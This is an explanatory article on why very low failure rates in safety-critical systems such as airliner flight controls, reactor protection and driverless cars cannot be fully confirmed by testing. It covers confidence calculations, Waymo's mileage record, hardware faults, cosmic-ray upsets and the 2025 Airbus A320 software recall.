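# Limits on confidence in very low failure rates for safety-critical systems

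## Failure rates, safety targets and what confidence in them means

Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can kill people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor, or the software that steers a driverless car. Regulators and manufacturers state the safety they want from such a system as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, which in the most demanding uses is about one per billion hours. The system's physical parts and inputs limit how low its failure rate can be. There is also a limit on how confident anyone can be about that rate, because no amount of evidence can make them completely sure how low it is. Discussions of safety often confuse these two limits, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

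### Faults, failures and rates

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from the behaviour that a system's designers specified or its users reasonably expect. A fault is a defect that can cause a failure, such as a cracked brake hose or a line of code that mishandles a negative speed reading. A fault can be present before any failure occurs, as when a car is driven for a week with a cracked hose before its brakes fail.

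The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails, because many faults never cause a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures from the 1980s on faults in large IBM software products. About a third of those faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can therefore contain thousands of faults and still work well.

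The failure rate is the frequency of dangerous failures, and its unit depends on how the system is used. Flight controls work continuously, so engineers count their failures per hour. For cars, they usually count failures per mile. A reactor protection system has to act only when the reactor strays outside its limits and must be shut down. Each such occasion is called a demand, so the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand. Littlewood gives a requirement of 10⁻³ per demand for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft flight control. These requirements are closer than they look. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, 10⁻³ per demand would mean an average of one failed shutdown in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour.

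A program that fails on a particular input will fail on that input every time until someone repairs it. Its failures can still be given a probability, because nobody knows when the next such input will arrive.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless shuttle on a university campus, the top claim might be that the shuttle injures someone no more than once in ten million miles on its fixed route. Smaller claims would support it, for instance that the brakes stop the vehicle within a certain distance in the rain, and test records would support those. The rate in the top claim is the claimed bound, p. Developers normally aim for a lower rate, the engineering goal ε, to leave a margin.

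The shuttle probably also contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, typically a neural network that detects pedestrians. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it labels most of a large set of example images correctly, so no engineer writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Conventional safety assurance relies on people understanding almost completely how a critical part works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present.

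### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known extreme target comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airliners, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this requirement into a rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, or 150 million to 1.5 billion hours in the air. An event that is not expected in that time must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour or less.

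The fit is loose at the upper end, since over 1.5 billion hours an event with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only about a 22% chance of never happening. The origin of the number, which the FAA guidance recounts in an appendix, helps explain this. In the 1960s the British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these arose from the aircraft's own systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Because adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against that ceiling proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

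So the 10⁻⁹ figure rests on a rounded accident rate, a rough percentage and an assumed count. It applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval either. Designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however improbable, and show that the aircraft would survive.

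For cars, the usual benchmark is the record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths and nearly 3 trillion miles driven. The rate in 2024 was similar, at 1.20.

How much safer driverless cars should be than human drivers depends partly on public attitudes. Bloomfield and Rushby think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people. Respondents would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones,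 but half of them hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the present one. Bloomfield and Rushby's factor of 100 is therefore closer to what people hope for than to the minimum they would tolerate.

| | Deaths per mile | Deaths per hour at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, US, 2013 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 times safer | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 times safer | 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

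The lower rows bracket the aviation figure, but they cover the whole vehicle and every cause of death, whereas 10⁻⁹ covers one failure condition among a supposed hundred. Set beside the 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's systems, a car 100 times safer than today's drivers would have to meet a target about thirty times stricter. (An air crash kills far more people at once, which is some reason to hesitate over the comparison.)

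### The model of independent demands

To judge from evidence whether a system meets its target, statisticians need a model of how failures occur. The simplest is a Bernoulli process, in which the system fails with the same probability p on each demand, regardless of what happened on earlier demands.

If a system fails each demand independently with probability p, its chance of surviving n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the chance depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. A system that fails once in a thousand demands on average has a 37% chance of completing a thousand demands without failure, and about a 1% chance of completing 4,602. For a system that runs continuously, the formula has the same exponential form, with hours in place of demands.

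Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the model to driverless cars, with each mile as one demand. They acknowledge that it is an approximation. A constant p assumes that neither the car nor its roads change, but developers update their software during testing and move into new cities. Independence is also doubtful, because a car that fails in one mile of a foggy evening is more likely to fail in the next. The test miles also have to resemble the miles of later use, since a failure rate is defined only for a particular environment. Zhao and colleagues still think the model is good enough for many practical purposes. Its simplicity is also useful because a claim that looks hopeless under these assumptions will seldom become credible under more realistic ones.

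### Two meanings of confidence

If a protection system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, an assessor may report 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. This claim can be read in two quite different ways.

In classical statistics, confidence describes the test. Kalra and Paddock use the classical formula, which in the notation above is C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where C is the confidence. At 99% confidence, a system no better than the bound would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. This does not mean that the system that passed has a 99% probability of being better than the bound. As Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote, once the data are in, the true rate either lies inside the stated range or it does not, and no probability remains to assign.

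Bayesian confidence, by contrast, is the probability that the rate is below the bound, given the test results. The assessor starts with a prior distribution that expresses what they believe about the rate before the test, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results. Zhao and colleagues write that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", and a small example shows the difference.

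Suppose a bad system passes a test 5% of the time and a good system always passes. A careful manufacturer submits 100 systems, of which 10 are bad. On average, the 90 good systems and 0.5 bad ones pass, so a system that passes has about a 99% probability of being good. A careless manufacturer submits 100 systems, of which 90 are bad. On average, the 10 good systems and 4.5 bad ones pass, so the probability is only about 69%. The classical confidence is 95% for both manufacturers because the test is the same.

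People confuse the two readings partly because the numbers can coincide. If the assessor starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the Bayesian calculation requires almost exactly as much failure-free testing as the classical one. Zhao and colleagues find that the difference is always one mile. But a uniform prior is implausible for a car, because it gives even odds that the vehicle kills someone more often than once every two miles.

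A better starting point is what is known about the design. The prior confidence (θ) is the probability, before operational testing, that the developers have met their engineering goal. One could estimate it by finding what fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. θ is a single number rather than a full prior distribution, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a method for reasoning safely from this limited information.

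A claimed failure rate is incomplete without a stated confidence. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, points out that the same 4,602 failure-free demands support several claims: 10⁻³ per demand with 99% confidence, half that rate with 90%, and 0.15 × 10⁻³ with 50%. By the same calculation, they also support about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per demand with 0.1% confidence. Littlewood asked his audience whether they would be happy to fly if the regulator were 0.1% confident that the flight control software had reached 10⁻⁹. He added that DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software at the time, specified neither a rate nor a confidence.

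### The failure floor and fault-free software

A car with perfect software could still fail, for example if a tyre burst on a motorway. The true failure rate for a given design and technology therefore cannot fall below some value above zero, called the failure floor and written p_l. Zhao and colleagues include this floor in their model and suggest that accident statistics could supply its value. For illustration, they set it at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, far below their engineering goal of about 10⁻¹⁰. The 10⁻¹⁵ figure is a placeholder, since no accident record could establish a rate that low. At American annual mileage, it amounts to one death in more than 300 years.

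The floor is a property of the machine, so better tyres would lower it but more paperwork would not. Doubt about a safety argument comes from the assessors' limited knowledge of a fixed fact, and it can change even when the machine doesn't. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty. According to Littlewood, the software-based protection system at Sizewell B was originally required to achieve 10⁻⁴ per demand. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ instead because they were not confident enough in the original figure, although the software had not become any worse. The plant received its licence after they judged a separate backup system to be ten times better than they had thought.

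Software is "fault-free", or "perfect" as some authors put it, if it has no design fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Such software can exist. A short program may be correct, and because its instructions are fixed and do not wear out, it will then respond correctly to every input for as long as anyone runs it. But nobody can be certain that a given program is fault-free. A mathematical proof of correctness may contain a mistake, and, as Littlewood notes, the specification that the proof starts from may be wrong. Operating experience cannot settle the question either, because a program whose only fault causes a failure once in 5,000 years looks just like one with no faults. Assessors therefore speak of a probability that the software is fault-free.

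Even a braking program with no faults can issue the wrong command, because the computer that runs it can fail physically. An energetic particle can strike a memory chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, which engineers call a single-event upset, and an ageing circuit can return a wrong sum. An assessor might reasonably be 99% sure that the program is fault-free, and therefore that its design contributes no dangerous failures, but the failure rate of the program and its computer together cannot be zero.

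## How much can be shown by testing without failures

The most direct evidence of a low failure rate is a long run of operation without a failure. For classical confidence c in the bound p, the chance e⁻ⁿᵖ of surviving n demands at that rate must be no more than 1 − c. Solving for n gives the length of the test:

n = −ln(1 − c) / p

To support a claimed failure rate with 95% confidence, a test without failures must last almost exactly three times the average interval between failures at that rate. For 99% confidence, it must last 4.6 times that interval.

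In 2013, human driving in the US led to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. This is the best-known result of Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

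| Claimed bound | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand (reactor protection) | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile (US drivers) | 275 million miles | 422 million miles |
| 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile (100 times safer) | 27.5 billion miles | 42 billion miles |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (flight control) | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |

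A system that only just meets its bound has a 5% chance of passing the 95% test, so a system must be much safer than the bound to be likely to pass. A car twice as safe as human drivers would get through 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. If deaths occur during the test, the same claim can still be supported, but it requires a total of 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

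### Life tests and debugging records

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reviewed the statistical methods then available and concluded that none could quantify failure rates as low as aviation needs. They began with the life test, in which engineers run copies of a system and wait for failures. Their example system had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Ten copies reduce it to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. A test that stops at the first failure also gives only a very rough estimate, so a better one would take even longer.

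A quicker approach is to learn from debugging. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.0008 after the sixth. The drops were uneven, but the fitted curve falls to about a quarter of its previous value with each repair. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 repairs.

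The 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers running the program at its normal speed would wait about 340,000 years to see it. For the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape over eleven more powers of ten, which nobody can check.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. In the test record they analysed, from a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and testers remove them first. The remaining faults are hard to find, and removing them improves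 the program very little. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the original, and the only test of a repair is another long run without failures.

The one exception is a system that receives few inputs in service. Butler and Finelli point out that such a system can tolerate a higher failure probability on each input, so it needs fewer test inputs. If testers can also run those inputs much faster than they arrive in service, testing takes much less time. At a tenth of a second per test input, a system that receives ten inputs a second in service needs 1.14 million years of testing to show that it meets the 10⁻⁹ target. A system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. Flight control systems do not benefit, because they receive ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli were not optimistic about using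 this approach even for slow systems, because those usually do more computing per input and testers must also check whether each answer is right.

A reactor protection system is easier to test because engineers can simulate demands one after another, even though real ones may arise only once a year. At an hour each, 4,600 simulated demands take a little over six months, so it is practical to support a claim of 10⁻³ failures per demand by testing, though not a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

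The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is still reasonable for one critical system among many. Littlewood and Strigini note that it amounts to about a 10% chance of one or more such failures in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But that fleet would fly only about 10⁸ hours in total, a thirtieth of what the 95% test requires, so the aircraft would all be retired before anyone could confirm the rate from their record.

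### Even odds of running as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a failure-free run says about the future, which is usually what people want to know. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other information about it. They show that the probability of surviving a further t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand without one. The chance of no failure stays above 95% for only about the next 53 hours.

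The result seems low for a perfect record, but many failure rates are consistent with that record. A program that fails once in 100 hours on average would almost certainly have failed during a thousand-hour test, so the observer can rule it out. A program that fails once in 1,000 hours had a 37% chance of passing and has the same chance of passing again. One that fails once in 10,000 hours would very probably pass both times. If every failure rate is considered equally likely before the test, then averaging the chance of passing again over all rates, with each weighted by its chance of producing the clean record, gives exactly one half.

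An observer with no prior knowledge of the design must see a system run for 10⁹ hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another 10⁹. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but by less than one might hope. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The assessor must practically believe in those odds before the test begins, so nearly all the confidence has to come from sources other than the test.

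### What Waymo's mileage can support

Ten years after the RAND study, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has driven the distance the study calculated. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At that pace, its cars would have passed 275 million miles in July and 350 million in November.

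Deaths did occur during those miles, however. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a stopped Waymo in San Francisco. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists this as the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car. That September a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was then struck by another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, outside the five areas and after the end of the published data. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo.

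At the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and there were at least two. Two deaths in that distance show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, about twice the human figure. The comparison is somewhat biased against Waymo, because the national rate divides each death by the miles of every vehicle on the road, while a count for one company assigns the whole death to that company's miles. It also compares city streets with a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers "We Don't Know", which is still correct for deaths.

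If we count only deaths that the car's own driving caused, there may have been none through June on the accounts above, and the bound would fall to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. That bound would not be comparable with the human figure, which covers all road deaths, whoever was to blame. Blame is also hard to assign. In October 2025, a routing error led a Waymo that was not qualified for motorways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI reports that nobody was badly hurt and nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would exclude this crash because it includes only crashes in which something touches its vehicle.

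The evidence is far stronger for injuries because they are far more common. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. With three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, the rate is, at 95% confidence, below about a seventh of the human benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and gives an injury-crash rate 81% below that of human drivers in the same places.

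The mileage alone does not establish that a driverless car kills fewer people. A car that so rarely injures anyone seriously probably does, but that is an inference about how crashes work. A driverless car could have very few ordinary collisions and still, once in several hundred million miles, do something lethal that no human driver would do.

Showing that a system meets a target 100 times stricter than human performance would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 135 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026. A driverless fleet as large as the whole US car fleet would cover that distance in three or four days, but the decision to deploy it would have been made long before. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles, if roughly typical, is a rate nearly 70 times higher than this target, and even flawless driving cannot prevent every crash in which someone else hits the car. A claim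 at that level would therefore have to cover only deaths caused by failures of the car itself.

All these calculations also treat the fleet as one unchanging system, which it isn't. Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, reasonably, because dividing them would leave too few for each. More than half of the 271.3 million miles date from after September 2025. In July 2026 Waymo was adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and preparing to drive without a human in four more cities. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. By that standard, a release that stayed in service for three months and drove 50 million miles without a death would support a bound of only 6 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, more than five times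 the human rate. Restarting the count discards much relevant experience, but anyone who keeps the old miles needs evidence other than the mileage that the new release is no worse than the old one.

### Whether statistics apply to software at all

Standards bodies differ on this approach. In DO-178C, the current aircraft software standard, the US body RTCA warns that developing software to one of the standard's levels does not give that software a failure rate, and that the methods available for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission recommends statistical testing and includes a table of the failure-free experience needed for each level of safety. The strictest level requires 4.6 × 10⁵ demands or 4.6 × 10⁹ hours at 99% confidence,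 as calculated from the formula above. The table is guidance and not a requirement, and the Commission accepts that very low rates are extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

Daniels and Tudor quote Ladkin and Littlewood's argument for statistics, which is that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers who quantify the risk from every pump and valve in a plant cannot reasonably exempt the software that controls them.

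Daniels and Tudor reply that the model requires every run to have the same chance of failure, which is seldom true of real programs. They describe a program that fails when its counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 successful runs, the statistics support great confidence in the program, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. They also object to adding up the hours of many copies, since running a million copies for an hour each does not test what happens in the second hour.

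These examples are valid, but they are stronger objections to careless testing than to the use of probability. The calendar test left out an input that was certain to occur in service, and Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. For the counter, a tester could treat the whole period of operation between restarts as one demand. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. The practical disagreement is over whether anyone can know that a test of a complicated program was representative. The sceptics have a strong point here, because a driverless car's software stores a great deal of information about earlier inputs and its surroundings never repeat exactly.

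If the sceptics are right that the statistics produce too much confidence, the 275 million miles given by the formula is a minimum.

Their alternative is to rely on disciplined development and mathematical proof, and they cite aviation's record as support. By 2021 about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements. The record is impressive, but citing it is itself a statistical argument from service without failures, and it leaves out accidents caused by faulty requirements. Daniels and Tudor explain that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. A good method also doesn't guarantee that the next product will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini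 calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%, far below the near-certainty needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Whether simulated miles can fill the gap

Simulation resembles the accelerated testing that Butler and Finelli allowed for, because a data centre can run billions of simulated miles in the time a fleet drives a few million real ones. However, a simulated mile can replace a real one as test evidence only if it would provoke the same failures and if hazards occur as often in the simulator as on the road. Simulating a tornado a thousand times, for example, does not show how often a car will meet one.

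Suppose the failure rate has two parts, one from failures that the simulator would reproduce and one from failures it would miss. Ten trillion simulated miles without a death could bring the upper bound on the first part below 3 × 10⁻¹³ per mile. They would not bound the second part, which might include failures from a burst tyre, a damaged memory chip, or a reflection that the simulated camera does not render. Only real miles can bound that part, and 275 million of them without a death would bound it at about 10⁻⁸ per mile. Past a certain point, more simulation does not strengthen the claim unless someone can show by other means that the simulator misses very little.

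Simulation is more useful for narrower questions. Engineers can simulate a dangerous situation whose real frequency they know from crash records, and measure how often the car avoids a crash. Waymo did this with fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the car would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause.

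Evidence from records of human drivers' crashes cannot reveal deaths of a new kind. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, stopped after hitting a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Understanding AI, the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

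## Hardware faults and other physical causes of a lowest possible failure rate

The lowest possible failure rate (p_l) comes from physical failures such as burst tyres, broken sensors and memory chips that lose data. Most of these are rare by everyday standards but still more frequent than the strictest safety targets allow. The failure rate of a single unprotected chip can exceed those targets.

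### The FIT unit and hardware targets

Engineers usually give the failure rates of electronic parts in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure per 10⁹ device-hours, so a chip rated at 100 FIT fails on average once per ten million device-hours. If 10,000 such chips ran for 1,000 hours each, about one of them would fail. The rating does not mean that a single chip is expected to last ten million hours, which is more than a thousand years.

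Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition equals 1 FIT. If the failure of that 100 FIT chip were enough to bring down an aircraft, the chip alone would fail at 100 times the target rate. This is one reason the FAA does not let the safety of an airliner depend on any single part.

Two standards set targets in the same range. For functions that work continuously, the strictest level of IEC 61508 corresponds to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour (1 to 10 FIT), and the next level allows up to 100 FIT. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, sets targets below 10 FIT for its strictest level, D, and below 100 FIT for levels B and C. The ISO targets cover only random hardware failures, which result from physical processes such as ageing and occur at unpredictable times. For software and design faults, ISO 26262 prescribes how developers must work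 but sets no target rate.

At 30 mph, 10 FIT is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per mile, three times the death rate of a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Most such failures would kill nobody, but a car has several functions at this level, so hardware faults alone could account for much of the death rate that such a strict target allows.

### Wear-out and breakage

The simplest way to measure how often a part fails is to divide the number of failures in service by the total hours or miles of use. Accident investigations rarely report total use. For example, AirPro News' *NTSB: Thermal Plugs Caused AA Flight 3023 Tire Failure* (2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced a tyre failure that led to the evacuation of an American Airlines Boeing 737 at Denver to melted thermal plugs. Manufacturers fit these plugs so that an overheated tyre deflates instead of exploding.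 The finding explains this failure, but estimating how often tyres fail would also require knowing how many landings similar tyres survived.

Even with good records, the measured failure rate is an average over parts of different ages. New parts fail from manufacturing defects and old ones from wear, so the average may be wrong for both. Maintenance also changes the rate, because an operator who replaces tyres early has fewer burst.

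Data centres produce unusually good failure statistics because their owners log both the failures and the operating hours. Meta ran 16,384 Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 54 days to train its language model Llama 3. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in that time, about one every three hours, and attributes 47% of them to the GPUs, their memory or the links between them. That is about 197 hardware failures in 21.2 million GPU-hours, or about 9,300 FIT per GPU, nearly a thousand times the ISO target for level D.

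Most of these failures stopped the training run, so the engineers knew about them at once. A car can be designed to survive such a failure by having a second computer that can bring it to a stop. Aircraft have similar backups. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes an A320 that lost both electrical generators on its approach to Jacksonville in August 2023. A ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airflow to generate power, deployed automatically, and the aircraft landed with no injuries to the 91 people on board.

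A faulty sensor that keeps sending plausible values can be more dangerous than one that stops working. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, and more than 100 people were hurt. One of its three air data units had sent bursts of false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. Two bursts 1.2 seconds apart led the flight control computers to push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. Australian investigators attributed the accident to the combination of the faulty unit and a limitation in the software, and Airbus redesigned how the software processed those readings. The sensor's failure rate alone would not have predicted the accident rate, which also depended on how the software handled false readings.

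### Single-event upsets

A single-event upset leaves the chip undamaged, and the next value written to the affected memory cell removes the error. To measure how sensitive a chip is, engineers put it in a particle beam and count the changed bits. The result is a cross-section, σ, the effective target area of one bit. They multiply it by the flux, Φ, which is the number of particles that cross a unit of area per hour where the chip will work:

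upsets per bit per hour = σ × Φ

The flux is far higher at cruising altitude than on the ground, so the same chip has more upsets in an airliner than in a car.

On 11 November 2025, a solar storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level, according to the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025). *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar monitoring centre SIDC, quotes an estimate that aircraft memory could have suffered around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6 per hour per gigabyte. A gigabyte holds 8 × 10⁹ bits, so each bit normally changes about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, or 0.75 failures per billion hours (FIT).

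An aircraft whose survival depended on two unprotected bits would therefore miss the target of 1 FIT. Types of memory differ widely, and this estimate could easily be ten times too high, but even then an aircraft that depended on two unprotected bytes would miss the target.

Most upsets cause no failure. The changed bit may lie in memory that the program is not using, or the program may overwrite it before reading it. The rate of dangerous failures is the upset rate multiplied by q, the probability that an upset leads to a dangerous failure. Shielding and chip design affect the upset rate, while software affects q.

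### What error-correcting memory and lockstep processors miss

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data, typically 8 for every 64 data bits. The memory controller uses them to correct any single changed bit in a word and detect any two. It also periodically reads and rewrites the whole memory, a process called scrubbing, to stop errors from accumulating.

By a rough calculation, this makes uncorrected errors in a gigabyte of memory some 30 million times rarer if the controller scrubs every hour, but their rate is still 180 FIT. At the normal cruising rate, a word of 72 bits has 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ upsets per hour. The chance of two upsets in the same word between hourly scrubs is about half the square of that, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A gigabyte contains 125 million words, so a double upset occurs somewhere in it about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 180 FIT. Scrubbing every minute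 would reduce the rate to 3 FIT. This calculation ignores the fact that one particle can change several neighbouring bits at once, so designers also spread the bits of each word across the chip.

Error-correcting codes protect data only while it is in memory. Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners typically have error-correcting memory, but that it does not help when a particle strikes the processor's own cache or registers. It also does not help with a wrong calculation. If a processor adds two numbers incorrectly and stores the result, the check bits will match the wrong result.

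Lockstep processors catch many wrong calculations. Two processor cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs and signals an error if they differ. The comparison cannot identify which core is right, so the computer must then restart or hand over to another computer. With three channels, a voter can accept the answer that two of them share. Neither arrangement catches an error that all the channels share, such as a false sensor reading or a fault in their common program.

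Software can also protect against upsets. Daniels helped write the A380's landing gear program, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If an upset corrupted one copy, the program restored it from the others. The program also counted the corruptions, but Daniels does not know the totals. He suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude and that good design usually hides them.

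### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details are from the NTSB's account, as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The drop lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French air accident investigators. It probably happened as control passed between the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's maintenance staff identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near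 Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Four weeks later Airbus told airlines to act before the next flight. Airbus explained in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one model of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same model did not have the problem, so airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, which took about three hours.

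The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the labour cost at $255 per aircraft for the roughly 550 US aircraft affected.

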